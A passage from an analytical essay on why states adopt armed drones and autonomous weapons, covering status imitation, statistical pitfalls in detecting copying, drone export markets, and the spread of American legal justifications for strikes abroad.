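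Still, citing a precedent does not prove that the precedent influenced the decision, because a government that has already decided to strike will use any precedent it can find. The evidence would be much stronger if a government had held back on legal grounds and then changed its policy after the early adopter acted.

### Status

Some governments acquire weapons partly as a symbol of statehood, like a flag. *The very model of the major modern military* (Eyre, 1997) makes this comparison in a study of how weapons spread between 1960 and 1990. The more a country interacted with the wider world, the more it displayed its sovereignty through a modern military. Sociologists call this institutional imitation, in which an organization copies the form of others that look modern and proper, whether or not that form helps it do its job. Countries that adopt a weapon early show others what a serious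 military owns.

*Boys and Their Toys* (Johnson and Shreve, 2023) examined arms imports from 1965 to 1999. Regimes whose military and industrial capabilities ranked higher than their recognition from other states, measured by their place in the network of alliances, devoted more of their arms imports to "status symbol" weapons: large ships, attack aircraft, air defenses and tanks. The pattern was strongest among personal dictatorships, and the analysis accounted for the threats each regime faced. It does not show whom the buyers were copying.

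According to Johnson and Shreve, a weapon must be expensive, easy to see, rare and able to attract other states' attention to work as a status symbol. Small autonomous drones are cheap, and targeting software is invisible, so status should be a weak reason to adopt either. A large drone shown at a parade would confer more status, and so might a new command with an impressive name. A country that barely trains with a weapon, or faces no threat that the weapon fits, may have adopted it for status. Secrecy and heavy use in combat would be evidence against that motive.

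Imitation can also slow adoption. Horowitz cites research on the Irish Army, which modeled itself on more powerful armies after independence, even when this did not suit its needs. An air force that wants to resemble the American one may keep buying crewed jets long after cheap drones would serve it better.

### Why timing proves so little

Max Weber pointed out that when a shower starts, people on a street put up their umbrellas at about the same time because they are reacting to the rain, not to one another. One person may be first because they had an umbrella handy. Similarly, the United States has the world's largest military budget, so it will often be the first to field a new weapon, and countries that field it later will seem to have followed, even if they were reacting to the same conditions.

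Researchers can learn more from the *hazard rate* than from comparing dates. The hazard rate is the chance that a state without a weapon will adopt it in a given year. If 20 states lack a particular drone model on January 1 and one buys it during the year, the hazard rate is 1 in 20, or 5 percent. The buyer then drops out of the count, since it cannot adopt the drone again.

Suppose the drone's price falls every year, and each of the 20 states buys it once the price drops to the most that state will pay. One buys in the first year, two in the second, four in the third and six in the fourth. The hazard rate climbs from 5 percent to 11, 24 and then 46 percent. It rises with the number of states that already have the drone, just as it would if states were copying each other, even though each state considers only the price.

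Comparing the early adopter's military partners with other states can also mislead. In a hypothetical group of 100 states without an autonomous drone, half are the early adopter's military partners. In one year, 30 percent of the states near a war adopt the drone, compared with 5 percent of the others. The partners are more likely to be near a war, which may be why they wanted a powerful partner, so they tend to adopt the drone at a higher rate even though no state copies another.

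| | Partners that adopt | Other states that adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Near a war | 9 of 30 (30%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Not near a war | 1 of 20 (5%) | 2 of 40 (5%) |
| All | 10 of 50 (20%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |

In the bottom row, partners appear twice as likely to adopt, as if they were following the early adopter. The rows above it show that partnership made no difference, but an analyst who had not recorded which states were near a war could not have seen this.

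Statisticians distinguish two versions of this problem. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) describes both among people: similar people tend to become friends, and friends then tend to share the same surroundings. The same is true of allied states, which often share an enemy before they sign a treaty and often buy from the same arms makers afterwards.

A famous study of copying seems to have mistaken the effect of marketing for the influence of peers. In the 1950s, sociologists followed doctors in four Illinois cities as they began to prescribe a new antibiotic, tetracycline, and concluded that the doctors influenced one another. In *Medical Innovation Revisited*, Van den Bulte and Lilien (2001) reanalyzed data on 125 of the doctors and added figures on advertising. One drug company had budgeted for about two mailings a week to every physician in the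 country. When they included marketing in their hazard models, the apparent copying disappeared.

Researchers sometimes still find evidence of copying after accounting for other influences. *The Role of Targeted Communication and Contagion in Product Adoption*, a study of physicians in Manhattan, found that nearby colleagues influenced adoption even after controlling for salespeople, other marketing and local conditions.

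Checks like these work only for causes that researchers have measured. In *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, Shalizi and Thomas (2010) proved that if unmeasured traits affect both who is connected to whom and how they behave, researchers cannot in general use records of connections and behavior to distinguish copying from similarity. More data of the same kind would not help. Researchers need to measure those traits or know enough about the case to rule them out.

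Their paper opens with the question parents ask about whether you would jump off a bridge if your friend did. Holding Joey back helps save Ian if Ian would jump because Joey did, but not if both would jump because the bridge is collapsing. Critics of democratic military AI think other countries follow the example democracies set, so restraint by democracies would help limit the spread of autonomous weapons. Their opponents think all these countries are responding to the same pressures, so restraint by democracies would not stop the others.

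Dates are more useful for ruling out copying than for proving it. In 2025, news reports said that people linked to Latin American drug cartels had joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly attack drones. But according to figures that Kempkey and colleagues cite, cartel drone attacks in Mexico had already risen from 5 in 2020 to 107 in 2021, the year before the Legion was formed. The training may have made later attacks more effective, but it cannot have started the rise.

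### Tests for the historical record

The routes overlap, because one successful strike can frighten a rival, impress an ally and bring the manufacturer new orders. Kempkey and colleagues warn that when several pathways have the same driver, analysts may count its effect more than once. Five checks help to tell copying from common causes, and one route from another:

- Sequence: did the follower start its program after the early adopter acted? An earlier start rules out copying of that act, though the follower may have feared what was coming.
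- Stated reasons: do officials or planning documents mention the early adopter? Private papers count for more than speeches, and reasons given before a decision count for more than excuses offered afterwards.
- Source of supply: did the weapon, its parts or its trainers come from the early adopter, from a rival exporter or from the civilian market?
- Exposure to the early adopter: among states with similar wealth and similar wars, did its rivals, allies or customers have a higher hazard rate than the rest?
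- Adoption where exposure was absent: did comparable states with little connection to the early adopter take up the weapon just as fast? If so, its example probably added little. Almost every government hears about a major American operation, however, so this check works better for supply and alliances than for news that a weapon works.

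## Armed drones: who acquired them and why

American drones carried out their first strike in Afghanistan in November 2001, and a year later the CIA used one for a targeted killing in Yemen. By November 2026, 54 states operated armed drones, according to *Civilian casualties continue to rise as armed MALE drones spread*, the latest count by Drone Wars UK, a British group that tracks and criticizes these weapons. The first three states to have them, the United States, Israel and the United Kingdom, were all democracies. If other governments tend to follow democracies into new kinds of warfare, there should be evidence of it in how armed drones spread.

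Most armed drones are not autonomous weapons, because a pilot flies them by radio or satellite link and decides when to fire. Most counts cover only medium-altitude, long-endurance (MALE) drones, such as the American Reaper and the Turkish Bayraktar TB2. MALE drones can circle for many hours, fire guided missiles or bombs, and return to base. These counts leave out loitering munitions and the small drones that both armies in Ukraine fly by the thousand.

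### From three states to 54

Three states had armed drones before 2011, and 18 more obtained them from 2011 to 2019, according to *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2020). Drone Wars UK counted 20 operators at the start of 2021, 43 at the end of 2023 and, in *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025), 48 by March 2025.

These figures don't match exactly. Three plus 18 makes 21 by 2019, one more than Drone Wars UK found a year later. The same three political scientists, Schwartz, Fuhrmann and Horowitz, counted only 18 possessors in total in another paper, *Do Armed Drones Counter Terrorism, Or Are They Counterproductive?* The Australian Army Research Centre puts today's number at 118, probably because it includes much smaller drones. Analysts also have to decide whether to count states whose drones have crashed or never flew.

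The change of pace is large enough to hold despite these disagreements. The table gives a rough yearly hazard rate for each period, assuming 193 states. The first two rows use the political scientists' count and the last two use Drone Wars UK's, so 2020 falls between the two pairs.

| Period | New possessors | Chance per year | Main source for new possessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002–2010 | 2 | about 0.1% | Israel built its own, Britain bought American |
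| 2011–2019 | 18 | about 1% | China |
| 2021–2023 | 23 | about 5% | Turkey |
| 2024–November 2026 | 11 | about 3% | Turkey |

For nine years after the first American drone strikes, almost no other country acquired armed drones. The rate of acquisition rose about tenfold when China began exporting them, and several-fold again when Turkey did. Drone Wars UK suggests three possible reasons for the recent slowdown. Baykar, the Turkish company that makes the TB2, may be unable to build drones fast enough, most states that want and can afford them may already have them, or buyers may be waiting to see whether cheap one-way attack drones are a better purchase.

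### What kinds of states acquired them

*Droning On* (Fuhrmann and Horowitz, 2017), the first systematic study of drone proliferation, found that states with territorial disputes or a terrorism problem were more likely to seek drones. Democracies and autocracies were both more likely than mixed regimes, which combine features of the two, to develop armed drone programs. A state's technological capacity strongly predicted whether it would get the most sophisticated models.

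Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022), in *Who's prone to drone?*, examined separately which countries pursued armed drones and which obtained them between 1994 and 2019. Threats such as terrorism explained only part of the pattern. From 1994 to 2010, whether a country was a democracy made no significant difference. From 2011 to 2019, non-democracies were significantly more likely to pursue armed drones and to obtain them. Horowitz and his coauthors attribute the change to China's entry into the export market, since China sold mostly to non-democracies.

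According to their 2020 article, which Al Majalla reprinted, a non-democracy was over eight times as likely as a democracy to acquire armed drones from 2011 to 2019. Eleven of the 18 countries that newly acquired armed drones bought them from China, and nine of those 11 were non-democracies in the year they first acquired them. Even so, most non-democracies had no armed drones in 2019.

The two studies may seem to disagree about regime type because they group countries differently. If autocracies and democracies were both more likely than mixed regimes to acquire armed drones, combining autocracies and mixed regimes as "non-democracies" could cancel out the difference, which would fit the null result for the years before 2011. That result is also weak evidence that regime type was irrelevant, at least for obtaining drones, because only three states had them by 2010, too few for any statistical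 method to show much.

The supply shock is a convincing explanation for what happened next, but demand may have changed at the same time. The Arab uprisings began around 2011, and the Islamic State seized much of Iraq and Syria in 2014. *Drone Proliferation Matters, But Not For the Reasons You Think* (Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2016) describes a particular reason for autocrats facing rebellion to want armed drones. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on their fellow citizens, and a ruler with drones has to persuade far fewer soldiers to do so. Even if the United States had never used an armed drone, some autocracies would probably have looked for them in those years, and China was ready to sell them.

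The 2022 study also found that status-seeking states were more likely to pursue armed drones. Drone Wars UK's *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026) includes some likely examples. Turkmenistan showed three TB2s at military parades in 2021 and 2022, and nobody outside the country knows whether they work. Kazakhstan has had two Chinese Wing Loong drones since 2017, apparently for prestige. But a state can parade its drones and also have a military use for them. Djibouti showed off its TB2s on Independence Day in 2022 and confirmed a strike on insurgents less than three years later.

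American drones were the most famous in the world when most of these governments were looking to buy drones, so American use may have helped make them prestigious. But the status finding is about what kind of state wanted drones. It does not identify which country those states wanted to imitate, and by 2021 that could have been Turkey.

### The missile rule and the sellers

The United States used armed drones freely but rarely sold them. One reason was the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a voluntary arrangement begun in 1987, in which now 35 countries try to limit the spread of missiles and other systems that could deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Members apply a "strong presumption to deny" exports of Category I systems, which can carry more than 500 kilograms farther than 300 kilometers (Kuramitsu, 2025, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*).

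The Missile Technology Control Regime covers drones because, when it was negotiated in 1987, militaries used them mainly as one-way targets for testing missiles or for short surveillance flights, so negotiators grouped them with missiles. A Reaper takes off, circles and lands like an airplane, but the regime treated it much like a ballistic missile. From 2011 to 2019, the United States exported armed drones to only one country, France.

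China never joined the regime, but it claims to follow the guidelines and says that the models it exports fall just below the Category I limits. It also places fewer conditions on buyers than the United States does. A 2015 American policy required buyers to obey international law and not to use drones for unlawful force against their own people, and even France at one point needed Washington's permission to deploy its Reapers. Xu Guangyu, a retired Chinese general, called it an advantage that China does not "make demands over other governments' status and internal policies."

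Some American partners bought Chinese drones. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates turned to China when American companies could not supply them, according to New Lines Institute's *As Drones Proliferate, Authoritarian Regimes Profit*. Iraq and Jordan also bought from China. All four had seen American drones operate in their region and probably would have bought them if the US government had allowed it.

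Turkey needs a different explanation, since it belongs to the regime. The TB2 carries about 150 kilograms, well below the Category I payload threshold. *Turkey's Drone Industry* (Sainz, 2026) traces the industry to state-backed production that followed foreign sanctions on Turkey. The Turkish army received its first TB2s in March 2016 and was using them against the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) by September. Turkey therefore had an insurgency at home and a reason to avoid foreign suppliers, and after a few years of fighting it had a tested drone to sell.

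The *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, covers 633 transfers of military drones, armed and unarmed, between 1995 and September 2023. From 2018 onward, China, Turkey and the United States made 69 sales of armed drones to 40 countries. Turkey made 65 percent of these sales, China 26 percent and the United States 8 percent. These figures exclude Israel and Iran, so they are not shares of the world market. Feldstein (2023) names Iran, Israel and Turkey as the main drivers of drone exports in *How Global Demand for Military Drones is Transforming International Security and Geopolitics*, and attributes this to low costs, better drones and few restrictions on buyers.

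Drone transfers rose fastest in Africa, where CNAS recorded 33 in the 25 years to the end of 2019 and 51 in less than four years after that. Small Wars Journal (2026) counted 587 Chinese, 291 Turkish and 247 American military drones on the continent, but only 29 of the American drones dated from after 2020.

The United States has since tried to win back customers. In July 2020 the Trump administration announced that it would treat drones slower than 800 kilometers per hour, including the MQ-9 Reaper, as a less restricted category. This change had done little for American sales by the time CNAS published its figures. In September 2025 the State Department went further and said it would review drone exports as it reviews exports of fighter aircraft. An official told Reuters that the aim was to stop "ceding that space to Turkey and China". Reuters also reported that the 2025 change could allow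 Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 Reapers.

Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann concluded in 2020 that American restrictions had not prevented armed drones from spreading and had mostly left democratic allies at a disadvantage. CNAS similarly blames the restrictions for the rise of Chinese and Turkish competitors. Both judgments fit the years after 2011 better than the years before. While the United States and Israel were the only countries with a mature armed drone to sell, only three states had one. American restraint may have helped keep the number that low for a decade, or China may have had nothing ready to export. In either case, restraint by one seller could not stop armed drones from spreading once another seller entered the market.

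### Allies that had the drones but not the missiles

Several European governments owned American drones for years without arming them, although they had the pilots and ground stations and knew more about American drone strikes than almost anyone. This suggests that watching the United States use armed drones is not enough to make a government adopt them.

Italy, France, the Netherlands and Germany all waited before acquiring armed drones. Italy flew unarmed Predators from 2005 but did not operate armed drones until late 2023, even though the United States had approved the sale of armed Reapers in 2015. France flew unarmed Reapers from 2014, began to arm them in late 2019 and carried out its first strike, in Mali, that December. The Dutch parliament voted to arm its Reapers in April 2022, two months after Russia invaded Ukraine, and the defense ministry confirmed in August 2026 that they were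 flying with weapons. Germany agreed to buy armed drones in 2022 after a long public debate about whether they were ethical and legal.

Budgets and American export rules caused some of the delay, especially in Italy. Still, France armed its drones during its own war against jihadists in the Sahel, and the Dutch voted to arm theirs after Russia invaded Ukraine. The timing suggests that these countries responded more to their own security threats than to the American example, which had been available to all of them since 2001. The example may have worked slowly by making armed drones seem normal, but a government that acted only after 18 years and an invasion was probably not following it very closely.

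Turkish drone sales give some support to the idea that limited supply had also kept democracies from acquiring armed drones. Poland ordered 24 TB2s in May 2021 and became the first NATO country to buy Turkish armed drones. Romania and Croatia bought them later.

### Azerbaijan's victory in 2020

In the fall of 2020 Azerbaijan defeated Armenia in a six-week war over Nagorno-Karabakh, a disputed region inside Azerbaijan that ethnic Armenians then controlled. Azerbaijan had ordered TB2 drones from Turkey only that June, and they arrived so quickly that Turkish contractors may have flown them. Drones destroyed Armenian tanks, artillery and Soviet-era air defenses, and videos of the strikes spread around the world.

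Azerbaijan also used loitering munitions, which provide the best evidence that demonstrations can create demand. The technology dates from the late 1980s, but according to CNAS it attracted significant international interest only after Azerbaijan's success. Because it had been available for thirty years, the jump in demand is hard to attribute to a new seller. But CNAS's summary gives no year-by-year sales of loitering munitions to support this account. Russia also invaded Ukraine only 15 months after the ceasefire, so many of the later orders may owe more to that war than to Azerbaijan's success.

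The number of operators of larger drones also rose fastest just after the war, more than doubling between the start of 2021 and the end of 2023. All six countries that CNAS recorded as acquiring military drones for the first time in 2022 bought TB2s. CNAS credits both "good press" from Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine and Turkey's fast deliveries. But Turkish exports had started before the war. Qatar ordered TB2s in 2018, and Ukraine received its first in 2019.

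Many more states responded to Azerbaijan's war than had responded to American strikes. Part of the reason is that a government impressed by the Predator in 2002 had nowhere to buy one, while in 2021 it could buy the TB2 from Baykar. Morocco's order for 13 TB2s, which it confirmed in April 2021, cost $70 million, or a little over $5 million each, far less than a modern fighter jet.

Azerbaijan's campaign was also a better guide than the American one to what most governments could do with drones. The United States used drones to hunt small groups of militants who could not shoot back, with help from satellites and a worldwide network of bases. A government without such a network, or without militants to hunt, had little to learn from that. Azerbaijan, a country of about ten million people, used drones to help beat a regular army, and most governments have more in common with it than with the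 United States.

Azerbaijan is an autocracy, and its weapons came mainly from Turkey and Israel, so the most influential demonstration of armed drones in the record owed little to the conduct of the United States. The demonstration supports the critics' broader idea that governments learn from each other's wars, but it also suggests that if a democracy showed restraint, other governments would still have plenty of other wars to learn from.

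Ukraine provides a more direct case of copying. Its soldiers pioneered the use of small racing drones as cheap guided bombs, and CNAS (2024) describes Russia as a "fast follower" that soon did the same. Russia was copying an enemy whose weapons were killing its troops, and it needed no reassurance that such attacks were acceptable. Democracies also copy autocracies. During its 2026 war with Iran, the United States attacked Iranian targets with a drone modeled on Iran's Shahed-136.

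### The skeptics and the wars that followed

Ten years ago, some well-informed scholars doubted that armed drones would spread far or matter much. *Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare?* (Gilli and Gilli 2016) argued that drones need extensive support, which commentators ignored when they warned that other countries would emulate American targeted killings once they had drones. A single Reaper or Global Hawk (a large surveillance drone) required 300 to 600 skilled people to handle its communications, computers and software. It also needed satellite links and other aircraft that could act on what it saw. Even the United States, which had the most experience with drones, blamed human error for 40 percent of its drone crashes.

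Their 2016 article, *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?*, tested the argument on loitering munitions, surveillance drones and uncrewed combat aircraft. They found that the United States, Britain, Germany and France had all struggled to produce or adopt such systems. If rich countries with advanced militaries found it this hard, poorer ones would presumably fail. The article concluded that drone strikes "would still not proliferate".

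Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann accepted that drones were spreading, but expected the effects to be small in most settings. Drones of that generation flew low and slow, so any army with decent air defenses could shoot them down. The scholars expected drones to be useful to armed groups and to governments fighting terrorists or domestic opponents, but much less useful in wars between states. In *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation* (2016), they wrote that drones would rarely be "winning weapons". They also thought surveillance drones might calm some border disputes, because each side could see an attack coming.

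Gilli and Gilli underestimated how many countries would acquire armed drones. Burkina Faso, Mali, Niger and Togo all have them now, though none has anything like the American system of satellites and analysts. They didn't need such a system to bomb insurgents inside their own borders. Sellers also provided much of the missing expertise. Turkey trained many foreign crews, and contractors probably fly the drones of the Libyan National Army, a faction that Drone Wars UK includes in its list of 54 operators.

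Some countries struggled to use the armed drones they acquired. Iraq received at least four Chinese CH-4s in 2015, but only one still worked by 2019, according to an American military report. Jordan was so disappointed with its six CH-4s that it put them up for sale. Niger received TB2s in 2022 before it had finished building a base for them or training its pilots. In *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare*, Kreuzer reviewed ten years of evidence and found limited spread of "revolutionary strategic drones" but widespread use of tactical ones. States could not copy the American way of using drones, so they found a cheaper one. This fits Horowitz's theory that states adopt an innovation more readily when it costs less and disrupts their militaries less.

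The other group of skeptics made more accurate forecasts. In the first months of Russia's invasion, Ukraine's TB2s hit many advancing columns, but Russia destroyed at least eight of the drones, and observers have seen very few since August 2022. Marchetti, Gilli and colleagues studied Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022) and concluded that drones do not produce revolutionary effects by themselves. The forecast about domestic use was also accurate. By late 2023, 15 countries had used armed MALE drones for strikes inside their own borders, compared with 12 that had struck targets in other states.

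Small, cheap drones have since changed the argument. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that developments in Ukraine amount to a revolution in military affairs, meaning a lasting change in how armies organize and fight. Horowitz now writes of an era of "precise mass", in which militaries use large numbers of cheap, accurate and increasingly autonomous weapons (Horowitz and Kahn, *The New Era of Drone Warfare Takes Root in Iran*). The 2016 articles were about the drones of the time and listed swarms as something that could make later drones more important, so this is not quite a reversal. But anyone who used them to predict the 2020s would have badly underestimated the importance of drones.

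### How much American use explains

American use probably explains little about which states acquired armed drones or when. The long gap between American use in 2001 and wider adoption counts against a strong effect, as does the delay among some European allies. The states that adopted fastest after 2011 were mostly non-democracies buying Chinese drones, often while fighting an insurgency. Schwartz and colleagues found that armed drone programs were associated with significant reductions in terrorism. If the drones caused even part of that reduction, governments facing terrorism had a practical reason to want them.

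The United States may have had more influence on the sellers. New Lines Institute notes that Chinese companies advertised their drones as low-cost versions of the Predator and the Reaper. This is good evidence that American strikes had shown customers what an armed drone was for. Without those strikes, Chinese engineers might have started later or built something else, and the rush of the 2010s might have come some years later. But Israel was using armed drones by the mid-2000s and had used surveillance drones since the 1970s, so the idea would not have stayed secret for long.

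The acquisition data cannot show how long that delay would have been. Nearly every government knew about the American strikes, so there is no unexposed group for comparison. If the strikes made every government somewhat keener on armed drones, a study comparing governments would miss that effect. It would find only the factors that led some to acquire drones before others, such as a willing seller or a nearby war. A rise in acquisitions over time could be due to the American example, but it could equally be due to cheaper cameras and engines or the spread of jihadist insurgencies.

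The counts also treat acquisition as a single event, although a government may have wanted drones for ten years before anyone would sell them. India spent more than a decade trying to develop its own armed drone and many years trying to buy American ones. It signed a contract for 31 in October 2024, but delivery is expected in 2029, so India is still not among the 54. Records of what governments wanted in the early 2000s, and of what Chinese and Turkish designers were trying to match, would help more than another list of buyers.

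## Armed drones: how the legal justification for strikes spread

States can legally buy armed drones, but firing one into another country may violate the UN Charter. The Charter forbids states to use force against each other unless the Security Council authorizes it or, under Article 51, they are defending themselves "if an armed attack occurs". The United States used drones to kill people far from any battlefield in order to prevent future attacks. US officials defended these strikes partly by arguing that the war with al-Qaeda extended to wherever its members were, and partly by reading the right of self-defense more broadly than most governments did. If other governments adopted that reading, the American example could have made strikes easier to justify, even for states that bought their drones from China or Turkey.

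### Two arguments for striking abroad

Lawyers have long disagreed about whether a state must wait to be attacked before using force. Many accept that it may strike first against an imminent attack, and they usually define "imminent" by a standard that came out of the dispute over the *Caroline*, a ship that supplied rebels in Canada until British forces crossed into the United States in 1837 and burned it. Under that standard, the threat must leave "no moment for deliberation". Terrorist plots rarely meet it, because the plotters hide until the last minute. In his 2002 security strategy, President George W. Bush claimed a right to act against threats "before they are fully formed", but international bodies mostly rejected that claim.

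According to *Changes in the Law of Self-Defence?* (Schmidt and Trenta, 2018), Barack Obama's officials still required a threat to be imminent but changed what that meant. In September 2011 John Brennan, Obama's counterterrorism adviser, said that other countries increasingly recognized the need for "a more flexible understanding" of imminence. Six months later Attorney General Eric Holder said that officials weighed how long they had to act, the harm to civilians if they missed the opportunity, and the chance of preventing future disasters.

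Suppose a drone crew spots a bomb-maker on an empty road and expects him to reach a crowded city by nightfall, but nobody knows when he will next attack. Under the *Caroline* standard the crew must hold fire. Under Holder's standard the attack could count as imminent because the chance to prevent it is about to pass. In 2016 the State Department's legal adviser, Brian Egan, restored the immediacy of the threat as one of several factors in judging imminence.

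The United States also had to justify bombing a country without its government's consent, and it relied on what lawyers call the "unwilling or unable" test. Under this test, a state attacked by an armed group based abroad may use force in the host country without consent if the host government will not or cannot stop the group. The United States made this argument to the Security Council in September 2014, when it began bombing the Islamic State in Syria. Both arguments apply to crewed jets and commandos as much as to drones, and neither settles the separate legal debate about autonomous weapons.

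The International Court of Justice has avoided ruling on imminence, so the law depends heavily on what governments do and say. Customary international law consists of unwritten rules that form when states generally follow a practice and believe that the law requires or permits it. Rolling out a red carpet for visiting presidents is common practice but not customary law, because no government thinks the law demands it. Shared practice can also change how lawyers interpret a treaty without changing its text. In either case, a government has to acknowledge what it did and give a legal reason, so a secret strike has little effect on the law.

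### Eight states and five markers

To test Brennan's claim, Schmidt and Trenta compared four American allies (Australia, Britain, France and Israel) with Brazil, China, India and Russia. They searched speeches, policies and operations for five markers of the American reading:

- a claimed right to use force before any attack and without international authorization
- attention to the nature and immediacy of the threat
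- a window of opportunity to act
- the harm that missing the window would cause
- the likelihood that acting now will prevent later disasters

They concluded that many states, including China, India and Britain, had largely followed the American model. They did not claim that a new customary rule had emerged or that American conduct had directly caused the change.

Schmidt and Trenta's markers are easy to meet because almost any government that strikes first will talk about how dangerous the enemy is and what could happen if it waits. They also count implicit support, which makes it hard to tell a government that adopted the American reading from one that simply became more aggressive.

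China is their weakest example. They list it among the followers in their summary, but write in their conclusion that Brazil, China and probably Russia "have not displayed any of these behaviours so far". Much of their evidence is a 2006 Chinese defense report about seizing the initiative against a stronger military. That is a plan for a war over Taiwan or the South China Sea and has little to do with the law on striking terrorists. According to Just Security's *The United Nations in Hindsight* (2025), China said at a UN meeting in 2021 that a state may use force against an armed group abroad only if the host government consents, and it criticized "preventive self-defence".

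India is a better example. In 2002 Jaswant Singh, then finance minister, called preemption "the right of any nation to prevent injury to itself". India's foreign minister later said that his country had a much better case for preemptive action against Pakistan than the United States had in Iraq. The American precedent these officials cited was Bush's doctrine and the Iraq war, years before Obama's officials redefined imminence. In 2019 India bombed what it called a terrorist training camp in Pakistan and described the strike as preemptive, citing "imminent danger". The wording resembles the American argument, but India had its own reasons to strike, including its existing conflict with Pakistan and a suicide bombing in India only 12 days earlier.

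Russia used the second American argument before the United States carried out any drone strike outside Afghanistan. *Which States Support the 'Unwilling and Unable' Test?* (Chachko and Deeks, 2016) quotes a September 2002 statement by Vladimir Putin about places whose governments were "unable or unwilling" to counter terrorists. He meant Georgia, where Chechen rebels were sheltering. But when Obama announced in 2014 that American forces might strike in Syria, Russia's foreign ministry said that doing so without Syrian consent or a Security Council decision would be "an act of aggression". Putin had also warned that if preventive force became accepted practice, Russia would reserve the right to use it too. Critics worry about this sort of excuse, but Bush again set the precedent.

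Schmidt and Trenta found that Brazil, which faced no comparable terrorist threat, had changed its position least. They also discuss Pakistan, which killed suspected militants with an armed drone in 2015, but that strike was on Pakistan's own territory, so it needed neither American argument.

The American position drew partly on British and Israeli ideas. Obama's lawyers cited a 2006 ruling by Israel's Supreme Court when they justified killing Anwar al-Awlaki, an American-born cleric who had joined al-Qaeda. Egan's list drew on criteria published in 2012 by Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office. Britain and Australia did move closer to the American position. Britain's attorney general endorsed Bethlehem's approach in January 2017, and Australia's did the same three months later.

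### Counting supporters of the test

Chachko and Deeks have kept a list of governments' positions on the unwilling-or-unable test since October 2016. The list now includes statements made as late as 2019, so these totals are higher than the original ones.

| Position | States |
|---|---|
| Explicit endorsement (10) | Australia, Britain, Canada, Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Netherlands, Russia, Turkey, United States |
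| Implicit endorsement (3) | Belgium, Iran, South Africa |
| Ambiguous (10 entries) | Colombia, Denmark, Ethiopia, France, India, Norway, Portugal, Rwanda, Uganda, and a group of ten Arab states |
| Objectors (6) | Brazil, Cuba, Ecuador, Mexico, Syria, Venezuela |

Chachko and Deeks classify each state by the closest it ever came to endorsing the test. Russia therefore counts as a supporter despite its objections over Syria. Iran also counts because it used similar reasoning to attack an opposition group in Iraq in the 1990s, although it called American strikes in Syria illegal in 2014. South Africa counts because its apartheid government raided neighboring countries. The Czech Republic counts even though its defense ministry said it wasn't sure whether the test was part of customary law. Without these four, nine supporters remain: seven NATO members, Australia and Israel.

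Kevin Jon Heller, an international lawyer, had counted far fewer a year earlier. In Opinio Juris' *That “Broad Consensus” for Unwilling/Unable Just Got Less Broad*, he found at most four supporters and at least one state, Russia, that rejected the test. The counts differ partly because Britain, Germany and Belgium made their clearest statements after he wrote, and partly because he demanded firmer evidence of support. His evidence of Russian opposition was a Facebook post by a foreign ministry spokeswoman, but another lawyer, Marty Lederman, replied that she might only have been asking what France's legal basis was.

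In the same exchange, Heller cited the Belgian scholar Olivier Corten's list of 12 states that wanted action against the Islamic State in Syria to have the Syrian government's consent or cooperation. The list included Brazil, China, India and Russia, the four non-Western states that Schmidt and Trenta studied, so they accepted the looser reading of self-defense less fully than the summary of that study suggests.

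Neither count is close to the number of states needed for a worldwide norm. Schmidt and Trenta use Finnemore and Sikkink's tipping point, which today would be about 64 states. Even if every ambiguous state on Chachko and Deeks's list were a supporter, the total would be 32. Schmidt and Trenta reasonably add that powerful states and those with armed drones matter more than others, but China, India and Russia all belong in that group.

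The list does contain good evidence of borrowed language. In its 2014 letter to the Security Council, the United States wrote that states must be able to defend themselves when the government "where the threat is located is unwilling or unable" to prevent attacks. Canada used almost the same sentence in March 2015, and Australia did so in September. Both were joining an American-led campaign that Iraq had requested, so their lawyers had strong reason to coordinate. The phrase is older than armed drones. Israel's ambassador used it at the UN in 1981 to defend attacks in Lebanon, and Turkey used it in 1996 about Kurdish fighters in Iraq.

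### What silence means

Most of the UN's 193 members have said nothing clear about the test. In 2018 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, concluded that states' failure to react to a practice over time can be evidence that they accept it as law, but only if they were in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction.

Pablo Arrocha, a legal adviser to Mexico's UN delegation, argued in Just Security's *An Insider’s View of the Life-Cycle of Self-Defense Reports* that most governments were not in that position. A state that uses force in self-defense must report it to the Security Council, usually by letter, but in 2019 the UN did not circulate these letters to all members. To find one in the UN's database, a diplomat needed details that appeared in the letter itself. The official digest ran two years late. Delegates could subscribe to a daily email,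 but it listed new documents only by reference number, so they had to open every file. Arrocha found it easiest to ask colleagues for copies.

His argument works better for legal claims than for the strikes themselves. Every foreign ministry knew that the United States was bombing Syria, and the Commission's commentary recognizes that some cases are so well publicized that a state must have known about them. A government could have objected without seeing the letter. But few governments wanted to seem to be defending the Islamic State, so their silence is poor evidence of what they believed about the law.

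Objections have since become easier to find. In 2018 Brazil and Mexico rejected the test at the UN, and the 33 members of the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States expressed concern about the growing number of self-defense letters. In a position paper, Mexico (2025) counted at least 78 invocations of Article 51 since 2021 and denied that silence meant consent. It also claimed that mainly a few Western states had embraced the test, citing the international lawyers Jutta Brunnée and Stephen Toope, who wrote a 2018 article on whether powerful states are "willing but unable" to change international law.

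Mexico also complained that a minority of states, all of which had invoked the test themselves, had kept the subject off a UN committee's agenda since 2022. If Mexico is right, the test's supporters did not expect to win an open debate. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of 120 mostly developing countries, reaffirmed in January 2024 that a state may defend itself only after an armed attack. India and Iran are members, however, so signing a group statement does not always stop a government from acting differently.

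### Reyaad Khan and Naw Kham

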